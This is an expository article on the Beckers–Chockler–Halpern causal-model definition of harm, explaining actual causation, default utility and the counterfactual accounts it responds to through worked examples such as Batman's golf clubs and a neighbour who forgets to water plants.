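# The Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition of harm in causal models, and how it measures harm

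## The problem of defining harm, and the causal models used to solve it

The Beckers–Chockler–Halpern (BCH) definition of harm is a mathematical test for whether an event harmed a person. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern first published it in 2022. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than an alternative outcome and also below a baseline of well-being called the default utility. They state the test using causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. In later papers, they extend the yes-or-no test to amounts of harm, uncertain outcomes and groups of people.

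*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) begins with the example of a road accident. An autonomous car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead. It could alert its driver, Bob, and allow him 10 seconds to react, but that is too long because the collision is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence instead, injuring Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car, and both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries. Bob complains that the car harmed him. He also believes that with a warning he would have escaped unhurt, for instance by swerving into the oncoming traffic and then back into his own lane.

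Whether the car harmed Bob by hitting the fence seems to depend on what that outcome is compared with. The manufacturer will compare it with the collision the car avoided, and Bob with the escape he thinks he would have managed. Most philosophical work on harm starts from such comparisons.

### The counterfactual comparative account and Bradley's criticism

The counterfactual comparative account counts an event as harming someone exactly when they would have fared better without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, puts this in terms of possible worlds, comparing how the person fares in our world with how they fare in the most similar world where the event does not occur. The account is intuitive and avoids objections that its competitors face. The philosopher Ben Bradley, in his 2012 article "Doing Away with Harm", thought it the most plausible account available, as de Villiers-Botha (2018), in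 *Harm*, reports, but he considered two problems, which he called "very serious", fatal to it.

One problem is preemption, in which one event causes an outcome that a second event would otherwise have caused. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

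The other problem is distinguishing between harming someone and merely failing to benefit them. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him, though Batman seems only to have failed to benefit him.

Bradley described the notion of harm as a "Frankensteinian jumble" and concluded that it "should be replaced by other more well-behaved notions". Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, quotes the end of the same article, where Bradley more bluntly advises moral theorists to avoid appealing to harm at all.

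Despite that advice, philosophers have not abandoned the account. In July 2026 the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, whose abstract appears in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), still called counterfactual accounts dominant, in a paper arguing against them. Defenders of the account have argued for it in different ways. Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), argues that what would have happened "otherwise" depends on the circumstances in which we ask, and that the account can use this flexibility to answer its critics.

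Hanna accepts more of the awkward verdict that Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs. In Bradley's full version of the story, the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Hanna reasons that the Joker harms Robin, if only slightly, by depriving him of a present, and that since the Joker does this only by changing Batman's mind, Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too. Someone who thinks that losing a set of golf clubs is no harm at all can reject the first step, and Hanna allows that the account could count only losses above a certain size. But if Batman had meant to give Robin a fortune, his change of mind would still count as a harm, and Hanna thinks it should. The defence is consistent, but it gives up the intuition Bradley started from.

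Immerman instead compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at all. In a case he discusses, an angry man chokes a philosopher, and would have dismembered him if not for what the man had learned in anger management. On the standard account, the man did not harm the philosopher, since the alternative was worse. Immerman's test counts the choking as harm because the philosopher would have been better off if the man had done nothing. In Bob's accident, the collision would have been worse if the car had done nothing, so by the same test the car did not harm Bob when it drove him into a fence. That may be the right verdict, but Bob would probably consider the question still open.

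Some philosophers give up the comparison and define harm by causation. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg describe this causal account, on which an event harms a person by causing her to be in a bad state, as one of the two most prominent accounts of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out that proponents of such accounts never formally define "cause", and they saw a chance to fill that gap. Theorists of causation had already dealt with preemption. David Lewis had used cases like the heart attack to argue that one event can cause another even if the second would have happened anyway, and formal definitions of causation now allow for this.

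### The papers, and why their authors wanted a formal definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern entered this debate for a practical reason. Human drivers and doctors can rely on an informal grasp of harm, but automated systems have none, so their designers need an explicit definition. One of their examples is a military drone that must choose whether to bomb a camp. It does, and the camp turns out to hold refugees whom a rebel group was about to kill. The drone seems to have harmed the refugees, though they would have died either way. In another example, a hospital uses software that reads brain scans more accurately than people do, but the software overlooks one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the software with a human reader, who would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that using the software was the best policy, and that the only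 fair comparisons are with outcomes possible under that policy.

They also had legislation in mind. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act contained more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful", and the Commission reported that stakeholders it consulted wanted the term defined. In Britain, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission were recommending that manufacturers of self-driving cars, not drivers, be legally responsible for crashes. The European Union's final *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not define harm. Recital 5 only lists physical, psychological, societal and economic harm as kinds of it, and Article 3 (in the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* page) defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The amendments of July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not add a definition.

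Beckers, Chockler and Halpern gave their yes-or-no definition of harm in a 2022 paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In a footnote, they credit a talk by Jonathan Richens with making them look carefully at harm. Richens was working with Rory Beard and Thompson on a rival definition, which compares an action with a default action. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) expanded the conference paper into *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, for the journal *Minds and Machines*. They treat the question of whether harm occurred as prior, since it makes sense to ask how much occurred only once we know that some did.

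In a separate paper, *Quantifying Harm*, presented at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2023) propose a measure of the amount of harm. They start with one person in a known situation, then move on to uncertainty and groups, and warn that simply adding up each person's expected harm can give inappropriate answers. In the abstract of their September 2022 preprint, they explain that measuring harm is useful in practice because someone choosing among several actions may want the least harmful one.

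### Variables, equations and contexts

One question Beckers, Chockler and Halpern raise is whether someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants, and then does not, has caused harm. Adding a frost makes the story a good size for showing how a causal model works.

Ana goes away for two weeks, and her neighbour promises to water the plants on her balcony. Let N be 1 if the neighbour waters them and 0 if not. Let Z be 1 if there is a hard frost before Ana comes back and 0 if there is none. The outcome O is 1 if Ana finds living plants and 0 if she finds dead ones. Two further variables stand for whatever lies outside the story: U₁ is 1 if the neighbour remembers the promise, and U₂ is 1 if the weather turns cold. The model then has three structural equations:

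N = U₁

Z = U₂

O = N × (1 − Z)

The last equation says that the plants live only if they get water and there is no frost. A structural equation works in one direction, so watering affects whether the plants live, but their survival has no effect on whether the neighbour watered them.

Formally, a causal model M is a pair. Its first part, the signature, lists the variables and the values each can take. Variables such as N, Z and O are endogenous, meaning that the model's equations determine their values, while U₁ and U₂ are exogenous, meaning that factors outside the model set them. The second part of M gives each endogenous variable a function that determines its value from the values of all the other variables. A graph of the dependencies has arrows from U₁ to N, from U₂ to Z, and from both N and Z to O. Beckers and colleagues consider only models whose graph has no loops, so that no variable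 depends on itself through a chain of others.

A context assigns a value to each exogenous variable. If the model has no loops, the context determines the values of all the other variables, which one can work out by following the arrows. The equations are deterministic, so Beckers, Chockler and Halpern represent uncertainty by assigning a probability to each context when they measure expected harm.

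### Interventions and the but-for test

Suppose the neighbour forgets and the weather stays mild, so that U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 0. Then N = 0, Z = 0 and O = 0, and the plants die. To find out what would have happened if the neighbour had watered them, we replace the equation N = U₁ with N = 1, keep the other equations, and solve the model again, which gives O = 1. Replacing an equation in this way is called an intervention. The formula [N ← 1](O = 1) means that O would be 1 if an intervention set N to 1.

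The intervention does not change U₁. In the altered model, the neighbour has still forgotten the promise, but the watering happens anyway. Accounts based on closest possible worlds work differently. Hanna and Klocksiem disagree over whether Robin gets the clubs in the closest world where Batman does not change his mind, and their answers depend on how firm Batman's intention was. In a causal model, the equations determine what happens, so there is no need to find the closest world. People can still dispute the choice of variables and equations, and Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that a causal model does not by itself settle whether harm occurred. They claim that the two sides cannot argue the question properly until they have specified the causal structure.

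The but-for test uses interventions. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the event. The table applies this test to the neighbour's part in all four contexts.

| Context | N | Z | O | O after an intervention that reverses N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour remembers, no frost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour forgets, no frost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neighbour remembers, frost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
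| Neighbour forgets, frost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When there is no frost, the neighbour's failure to water is a but-for cause of the plants' death. An omission can be a cause because N = 0 is a value of a variable like any other. When there is a frost, the outcome is the same whatever the neighbour does, so the failure is not a but-for cause.

### Adding utility

To define harm, the model must also include a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the person concerned. Beckers and colleagues single out one variable, O, as the outcome, and add a utility function u that gives each of its values a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). In a more detailed model, O would combine everything that matters to the person, such as health, money and pain. They combine these deliberately, to avoid asking how one part of an outcome affects another, and so allow interventions only on the outcome as a whole.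 The utilities are usually those of the person who may have been harmed, but someone deciding whether a parent harms a child by refusing it ice cream may prefer to use the parent's.

Say that living plants give Ana a utility of 1 and dead ones 0.6. The counterfactual comparative account now takes an exact form. An event X = x harms a person if three things hold for some alternative value x′:

- X = x and O = o are what actually happened;
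- O would have been o′ if X had been x′;
- u(O = o) is lower than u(O = o′).

This version allows any available alternative, whereas Hanna considers only the closest one. A two-valued variable like N has only one alternative value, so this difference does not matter here. If the neighbour forgets and there is no frost, Ana ends up at 0.6 when she would otherwise have been at 1, so she counts as harmed under this account.

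Both of Bradley's problems arise in this small model. Suppose the neighbour had never promised anything. The variables, equations and utilities can stay the same, because none of them represents the promise, so on this account the neighbour still harmed Ana. The same is true of anyone else who could have watered the plants and did not. The case of Batman's golf clubs has the same structure, and the definition will use the default utility to handle such cases.

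In a variant of the case, the neighbour forgets, the plants die of thirst in the first week, and the frost comes in the second. Ana ends up at 0.6, as she would have anyway, so there is no harm on this account, even though thirst killed the plants. The three equations don't represent whether thirst or frost killed them. The model needs more variables to represent this, and the test for causation has to use them.

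## How the definition decides what caused an outcome

If thirst kills Ana's plants a week before the frost would have killed them, the neighbour's failure to water them is not a but-for cause of their death, because they would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues therefore define harm using actual causation, which is broader. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it passes the but-for test when we hold some other variables at their actual values. If we hold fixed the fact that the frost did not kill the plants, they would have survived with watering, so the neighbour's failure to water them is an actual cause of their death.

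Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a first formal definition along these lines in 2001 and corrected it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use this modified Halpern–Pearl definition for harm. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) also uses it rather than the two earlier versions, because it is the simplest to state and the easiest to work with.

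### The three conditions

Beckers and colleagues write the definition with both contrasts spelled out. They define when X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, where o and o′ are different outcomes. Given a causal model and a context, three conditions must hold:

- AC1: X = x and O = o are both true in that context.
- AC2: there is a set W of variables, with actual values w, such that [X ← x′, W ← w](O = o′).
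- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the suspected cause and the outcome really happened.

AC2 extends the but-for test by holding some variables fixed. We intervene to change X from x to x′, and we also intervene to keep the variables in a set W at their actual values, even if the change to X would have altered them. AC2 holds if the outcome is then o′ for at least one set W, so to show that an event is not a cause we have to rule out every possible set. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. A single event that passes the but-for test is therefore always an actual cause.

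AC3 matters only when the suspected cause combines several events. Without it, dropping a lit match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire. The wording of AC3 changed a little between the 2022 and 2024 papers on harm, but the change doesn't affect their examples, where the suspected cause is a single variable and AC3 holds automatically.

### The heart attack and the cannonball

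In Bradley's case, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits his body. Let H be 1 if he has a heart attack, C be 1 if the cannonball hits him, and D be 1 if he dies. A model with only these variables would treat the heart attack and the cannonball alike, since either is enough to kill him. Beckers and colleagues add two more variables to record which of them did. S is 1 if Batman dies of the heart attack, and K is 1 if the cannonball kills him. The equations are:

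S = H

K = not-S and C

D = S or K

By the second equation, the cannonball kills Batman only if it hits him while he is still alive. The table gives the model's solution for what actually happened and for three interventions.

| | H | C | S | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set H to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set H to 0 and hold K at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
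| Set C to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed Batman and D would still be 1, so the but-for test fails. But the cannonball did not actually kill him, so K was 0, and AC2 allows us to hold K at 0. If we then remove the heart attack, Batman survives. The heart attack rather than its absence therefore caused him to be dead rather than alive. (The paper has "alive rather than dead" here, but the calculation shows that this is a slip.) If we also assume that Batman prefers being alive and that being alive is the default, the heart attack harmed him.

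The cannonball fails the same test. D can be 0 only if S is 0, and S was actually 1, so removing the cannonball leaves Batman dead whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

The same approach works for Ana's plants. We can add a variable T for death by thirst, equal to 1 − N, and a variable F for death by frost, equal to Z × (1 − T). The plants now live only if T and F are both 0. If the neighbour had watered them, the frost would have killed them, but if we also hold F at its actual value of 0, they live. So the neighbour's failure to water them caused their death. The model with three equations could not show this.

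### Why variables keep only their real values

In the third row of the table, a flaming cannonball hits a living man and does not kill him. The model's equations rule this out, so it arises only because the intervention on K overrides one of them.

Halpern allows actual facts to be held fixed because people argue about causes this way. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, we point out that her rock hit it and Billy's did not. Since Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, we can hold that fixed and ask whether the bottle would have shattered if Suzy had not thrown. The 2001 and 2005 definitions also let us suppose that Billy never threw, even though he did.

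That extra freedom produced bad verdicts. In a case from Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires another gun. A loads the gun, but B never fires it, and C shoots the prisoner dead. The 2001 definition lets us suppose that B shot and C did not. The prisoner's death then depends on A's loading the gun, so A's action counts as a cause. A definition of harm built on this would imply that A harmed the prisoner by loading a gun that nobody fired. The 2005 version blocks this verdict by adding a requirement. Under the modified definition it never arises, because we can hold B and C only to what they actually did, and changing what A did then makes no difference.

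A second case is also a problem for the 2005 version. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Both older definitions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival because it would have saved the victim if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the modified definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, and the other part is the assassin's decision not to use the poison. Halpern finds this reasonable but acknowledges that intuitions may differ.

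Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones, so the change can only remove causes. He knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and aims only to show that the modified definition is useful.

### Causal accounts of harm and Bontly's contrasts

On the older causal accounts of harm, an event harms a person by causing a state that is a harm for them. The accounts differ over what makes a state a harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg surveyed many of them in 2021, and Beckers and colleagues draw on that survey. On one version, the state must be intrinsically bad for the person. On another, the causal-counterfactual account, it must be true that the person would have been better off without the state.

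One of the survey's cases is a problem for the causal-counterfactual account. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes but does not have enough for the other. Riddler, who has his own can, is tempted to spray the other eye but decides that one is enough. If Batman had not ended up with gas in exactly one eye, it would have been because Riddler sprayed the other eye too. But if the Joker had not sprayed at all, Riddler would have left Batman alone.

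Let J be 1 if the Joker sprays, R be 1 if Riddler sprays, and O be the number of Batman's eyes with gas in them. In fact, J = 1, R = 0 and O = 1. Beckers and colleagues hold R fixed at 0, set J to 0, and get O = 0. The Joker's spraying therefore caused Batman to have gas in one eye rather than none, and they conclude that it harmed him.

The Joker's action passes the but-for test without holding anything fixed, because Riddler would have left Batman alone if the Joker had not sprayed. The causal-counterfactual account, however, depends on what would have replaced the state of having gas in exactly one eye. That would have been gas in both eyes, so Batman would not have been better off without the one-eye state, and on this account the Joker did not harm him by causing it. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by changing the Joker's action and calculating the outcome that follows, instead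 of removing the state itself.

In 2016, the philosopher Thomas Bontly proposed the account closest to the approach of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. On Bontly's account, an event e harms a person if and only if e rather than some contrasting event e′ causes a state s rather than another state s′, and the person is worse off in s than in s′. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern formalize this by using values of O for the states, utilities for "worse off", and AC1 to AC3 for "causes". They also add a requirement about the default utility.

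Bontly's contrasts are less exact than those of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. Carlson and Johansson (2019), in *Bontly on Harm and the Non-Identity Problem*, explain that unless a speaker names the alternatives, the context of the conversation determines which actions we are willing to take seriously as alternatives. In a causal model, the alternatives are the other values of X, and whoever builds the model has to list them.

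Bontly wanted to use contrasts to solve the non-identity problem, which concerns people who would never have existed without the act that seems to harm them. Suppose a community chooses a risky energy policy, and two hundred years later this leads to a catastrophe that kills a man called Mike. Under the safe policy, Mike would never have been born. Bontly argues that the choice harmed Mike because it caused the catastrophe to occur rather than not occur. He denies that the choice benefited Mike by giving him his sailboat, because without the choice Mike would have had no life at all, rather than a life without a sailboat. Carlson and Johansson reply that if the choice caused the catastrophe rather than its absence, then by the same reasoning it caused Mike to own a sailboat rather than not own one. It therefore also benefited him, and since his life was worth living, it benefited him overall.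 Their objection to Bontly's use of the contrastive account would stand even if the account were correct.

They also find it implausible that the choice caused Mike to die early rather than live longer, since he would not have existed under the safe policy. AC2 can allow this causal claim. If the model has a separate variable for whether Mike exists, we can hold it at its actual value while switching to the safe policy, and Mike then avoids the catastrophe and lives longer. We cannot do this if his existence is part of the outcome O, because Beckers and colleagues do not allow interventions on parts of an outcome.

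### Choosing the variables

The modeller's choice of variables can change what counts as a cause even in much simpler stories. In an example Halpern discusses, an engineer flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. If the model has one variable for the switch, one for which track the train takes, and one for its arrival, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival.

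A second model replaces the single track variable with two, one for whether the train went along the left track and one for whether it went along the right. The train did not actually go left, so we may hold that fixed. If we then suppose that the engineer did not flip the switch, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so flipping the switch is a cause of its arrival. If the train went on to kill someone beyond the junction, flipping the switch would be a cause of that death only in the second model, and so could count as harm only there.

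Halpern would exclude the second verdict by ignoring worlds that are less normal than the real one when testing for causes. A world in which the switch points left but the train does not go left is one of these. But this rule could also exclude better verdicts. In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour point out that Suzy's throw counts as a cause only because of a world in which Billy, an accurate thrower, throws and does not hit the bottle. If we ignore abnormal worlds, we can no longer conclude that Suzy broke it. Halpern answers that this world "does not seem so abnormal", but the reviewers think he says this only to save the result. The heart attack case is open to the same objection, since it relies on a world in which a cannonball hits a living man without killing him.

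Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use AC1 to AC3 without a normality condition, and they set aside the known cases in which people judge two stories with the same causal structure differently. This preserves the heart attack verdict, but it means that only good modelling can prevent the odd verdict about the train.

The modeller also decides which values a variable can take. In an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Betty is drowning in a river, and Veronica pulls her out by the arm, breaking it. If the model allows only this rescue or no rescue, the only alternative is that Betty drowns, so Veronica did not harm her. If the model also allows a rescue that leaves the arm unbroken, then the way Veronica pulled her out caused the arm to be broken rather than unbroken. Whether that was harm depends on the default utility.

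Beckers and colleagues do not expect there to be one correct model, and say that people who apply the definition will need guidelines for choosing a model. Halpern makes a similar point about a traffic accident in his lecture slides *Actual Causality*. An engineer blames the design of the road, a mechanic the brakes, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's depression. Halpern thinks all four answers are reasonable, and that they differ over which factors to treat as exogenous. In a lawsuit, though, each side could pick the model that suits it.

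### What a different definition of causation would change

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes research on actual causation as an "on-going" process, with two decades of proposals, counterexamples and new proposals. It reviews four prominent versions of AC2, including one that Beckers published in 2021. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern write that most of what they say about harm applies "without change" to other definitions of causation in causal models. They don't prove this, but their main examples support it. All three Halpern–Pearl definitions count Suzy's throw, which has the same structure as Batman's heart attack, as a cause. They also count every but-for cause as a cause, including the Joker's spraying.

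The choice of definition does change the verdict when two events happen together and each is enough for the outcome. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the lightning and the match are each a cause of the fire. Under the modified definition, neither passes AC2 alone, and only the two together are a cause. It follows that if two gunmen shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal, the two shots together harmed the victim but neither did so by itself, which is awkward for a definition meant for use in law.

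Adding variables to a model can change which events the definition counts as causes. In the example of a forest fire started by lightning and a match, Halpern adds separate variables for a fire from lightning alone, from the match alone, and from both. The fire came from both, so the first two variables are actually 0, and the definition lets us hold them there. If we then remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause for the same reason. Halpern defends the different verdict by arguing that someone who includes these variables must care how the fire came about.

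Rosenberg and Glymour give a worse case, in which a gang leader shoots a victim and an obedient henchman shoots at the same time, as he always does when the leader shoots. Either shot would kill. The leader's shot is a but-for cause, because if the leader had not fired, the henchman would not have fired either. The henchman's shot is not a cause, since the leader's would have killed the victim anyway. It is not even part of a cause, because the leader's shot satisfies AC2 on its own, and AC3 excludes anything superfluous. The reviewers call this "a morally intolerable result". They add that making the henchman's obedience merely probable does not help, since the probability that his shot is a cause is still zero.

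The result carries over to harm, so in this model a man who shoots someone dead on orders has not harmed the victim. Halpern's remedy for the forest fire works here too. If we add a variable for death from the leader's shot alone, we can hold it at its actual value of 0, and the henchman's shot becomes a cause. But the facts about who fired and who died are the same in both models, and a modeller would probably think of adding that variable only after deciding that the henchman's shot ought to count as a cause.

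## The default utility and the two conditions for harm

An event can cause an outcome without harming anyone. When Batman decides to keep the golf clubs, he causes Robin to go without them, but few people would say he has harmed Robin. Beckers and colleagues handle such cases with the default utility, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm.

### Causal utility models

A causal utility model has the form M = ((U, V, R), F, u, d). U, V, R and F are the exogenous variables, endogenous variables, possible values and structural equations of an ordinary causal model. The utility function u assigns a utility to each value of the outcome variable O, and the default utility d is a number on the same scale. Utilities range from 0 to 1 in the papers on the yes-or-no definition, while *Quantifying Harm* allows any real number.

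Suppose that X = x and O = o are what actually happened. Then X = x harmed the person if X has an alternative value x′ for which two conditions hold:

- H1: u(O = o) < d.
- H2: there is an outcome o′ such that X = x rather than X = x′ caused O = o rather than O = o′, and u(O = o) < u(O = o′).

The word "caused" in H2 refers to conditions AC1 to AC3, so we may hold other variables at their actual values when we look for a better outcome o′. Bontly's account lacks H1. The better outcome can still be below the default. For example, if the default is 0.9, an event harms someone who ends up with a utility of 0.3 but would have had 0.4 without it.

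H1 only compares the person's actual utility with the default. It does not involve the suspected cause X, so in a given context it holds either for every event or for none. The default does not appear in H2.

Beckers and colleagues think of the default utility d as depending on the context, so strictly it should be a function from contexts to utilities. They use a single number because their examples need only one. They also accept that anyone who claims harm occurred has to justify both the utility function and the default.

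### Failing to benefit

Let G be 1 if Batman gives Robin the golf clubs and 0 if he keeps them. Let O be 1 if Robin has the clubs and 0 if he doesn't, with O = G. Suppose Robin's utility is 0.6 with the clubs and 0.5 without them. Batman keeps them, and H2 holds because Robin's utility would have been 0.6 if Batman had given him the clubs. But Beckers and colleagues set the default at 0.5, since nothing in the story suggests that Robin is entitled to expect golf clubs. His actual utility equals the default, so H1 fails and Batman did not harm him.

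They then change the background so that Batman plays golf for a living, Robin is his long-serving caddy, and Batman has bought Robin a set of clubs before each season. A default of 0.6 is now plausible, and Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, reach the same pair of verdicts by changing the default action instead. In their example, a customer has already paid for his clubs and a shop clerk does not hand them over.

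In a more realistic case, Batman considers tipping his waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so Beckers and colleagues take the default to be the waiter's utility with a tip. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, they take it to be the waiter's utility without a tip. If the waiter's utilities are the same as Robin's, all four cases have the same equation and the same numbers except for the default.

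| What Batman does | Actual utility | Default | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps clubs that Robin had no reason to expect | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Keeps clubs that he buys for his caddy every year | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Leaves no tip in a country where nobody expects one | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Leaves no tip in the United States | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |

The same applies to Ana, whose utility is 0.6 instead of 1 because her plants died. If her neighbour promised to water them and forgot, we can set the default at 1, and the neighbour has harmed her. If nobody promised to water them, we can set the default at 0.6, and nobody has harmed her.

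Suppose a second neighbour, the woman across the hall, could also have watered the plants but never promised to, and neither neighbour waters them. The first neighbour's promise raises the default to 1, and since H1 does not depend on who did what, it now holds for both neighbours. H2 also holds for both, because there is no frost and the plants would have lived if either neighbour had watered them. The definition therefore implies that the second neighbour harmed Ana too. Letting the default vary between contexts does not solve this problem, because both neighbours fail to water the plants in the same context.

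We could leave the woman across the hall out of the model, but that is hard to justify unless we have already decided that she did no harm. Beckers and colleagues would more likely accept the verdict that she harmed Ana. They treat harm as morally neutral, since forest fires also cause it, so the woman may have harmed Ana without being to blame. They give the same reply to Richens and colleagues, who object with a version of the golf clubs story that includes a robber. The reply is consistent, but it means that H1 distinguishes harm from failing to benefit only when nobody else's conduct has put the person below the default.

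### Incomplete cures

H1 compares the outcome with the default, but Beckers and colleagues don't count an event as harmful merely because it causes an outcome below the default, since the default may be out of reach. Some diseases have no permanent cure, and surgery can at best give temporary relief. The patient's default, like anyone's, is to be alive and healthy. A successful operation leaves the patient below that default, but it would be odd to say that it harmed them.

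The simpler definition also fails where a full cure is available. In a case from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, Barney has a painful disease and can take pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday. He believes pill A alone will cure him completely and both together will cure him only partly, so he takes pill A and skips pill B. In fact, pill A alone cures him partly, and both pills would have cured him completely. Without pill A, nothing would have worked.

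A is 1 if Barney takes pill A, and B is 1 if he takes pill B. O is 2 if he takes both, 1 if he takes only pill A, and 0 otherwise. Barney would consider pill B only if he had not taken pill A, so B = not-A. The table shows what happened and the results of three interventions.

| | A | B | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
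| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the default is complete health, u(O = 2), Barney ends up below it and H1 holds. Taking pill A is also a but-for cause of his partial cure, so on the simpler definition the pill harmed him. H2 rules out this verdict because the only alternative to taking pill A is not taking it, which leaves him uncured whether or not we hold B fixed. That is worse than a partial cure, so taking pill A did not harm him.

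Carlson, Johansson and Risberg thought that Bontly's account also gave the wrong answer, because they compared the partial cure with the complete one. They reasoned that the closest world to one where Barney takes one pill is one where he takes both. Beckers and colleagues change A and calculate what follows, as they did with the Joker and Riddler, instead of looking for the closest world.

The last row of the table contains a verdict that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern do not discuss. If we set B to 1 and leave A unchanged, Barney recovers completely, so not taking pill B caused a partial cure rather than a complete one. With complete health as the default, that omission harmed him, which seems right.

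H2 requires only that some alternative would have been better, which matters when an action has several alternatives. In another case from the same survey, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he had not done that, he would have sprayed both, but he could also have left Batman alone. On an account that considers only the closest alternative, we compare one sprayed eye with two, so the Joker did no harm. Under H2 we may compare one sprayed eye with none, so if the default is that Batman is unhurt, the Joker harmed him.

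### Betty's broken arm

Veronica pulls the drowning Betty out of the river and breaks Betty's arm in the process. Whether this counts as harm depends on both the default utility and the actions the model includes. Let O be 0 if Betty drowns, 1 if she survives with a broken arm, and 2 if she survives unhurt. Shiffrin argues that Veronica harmed Betty because she could have rescued her without breaking her arm, and Klocksiem agrees that such a rescue seems possible. H2 holds only if the model includes such a rescue.

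| Default | Veronica can only break the arm or do nothing | Veronica can also rescue Betty without injury |
|---|---|---|
| Alive and unhurt, u(O = 2) | No harm | Harm |
| Alive with a broken arm, u(O = 1) | No harm | No harm |
| Drowned, u(O = 0) | No harm | No harm |

Beckers and colleagues discuss the first and last of these defaults. They think the last is "quite defensible", because presumably all that mattered to Betty was getting out alive, however it happened. That reason supports the middle row better. If the default is u(O = 0), no outcome in the model is below it, so nothing that happens to Betty can count as harm. Even someone who pushed her into the river and watched her drown would not have harmed her. A default of u(O = 1) also clears Veronica, but it allows the drowning to count as harm.

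A default is therefore worth testing on other things that might have happened to the same person. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem relies on context to determine the right comparison. Beckers and colleagues turn that into two explicit choices, the values of X and the number d, each of which others can examine.

### Can the default be set to give any verdict?

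Richens and colleagues see this freedom as a weakness. They object that the default utility is sometimes hard to interpret or to choose in advance, "beyond selecting whatever default utility gives the desired solution". If so, the definition does not tell us whether an event was harmful, because we decide that first and then pick a default utility to match.

Harm requires both H1 and H2, so if H2 fails, no choice of default can make the event harmful. Raising d cannot make Barney's pill A harmful, nor can it make Veronica's rescue harmful when there are only two options. But if H2 holds, the objection is right. The event then counts as harm exactly when d is above the actual utility, and the modeller can always choose a d that is above it or one that is not, because H2 guarantees that a better outcome exists.

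Richens and colleagues also describe a theft for which they argue no default is satisfactory. Bob has $1. Alice hacks into his credit card and steals $50. Eve takes pity on him and gives him $50, so he ends up with $1 again. If we hold Eve's gift fixed and remove the theft, Bob has $51, so H2 holds. But if the default is the $1 he started with, H1 fails and Alice did not harm him. Counting the theft as harm requires a higher default, and Richens and colleagues ask why Bob should expect to have more money than he began with. The default would also have to rise with the amount stolen for the amount of harm to match the theft.

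Beckers and colleagues accept the conclusion that Alice did not harm Bob. They argue that calling the theft harmful regardless of the repayment makes sense only if harm is a moral notion close to blame. That seems hasty, since Bob was short of money between the theft and the gift, and one can call that harm without blaming anyone. A modeller can represent it by letting O be Bob's money just after the theft. He is then $50 below the $1 he started with, so the theft harmed him. The default of $1 was reasonable in this case, and the problem was looking only at the final outcome.

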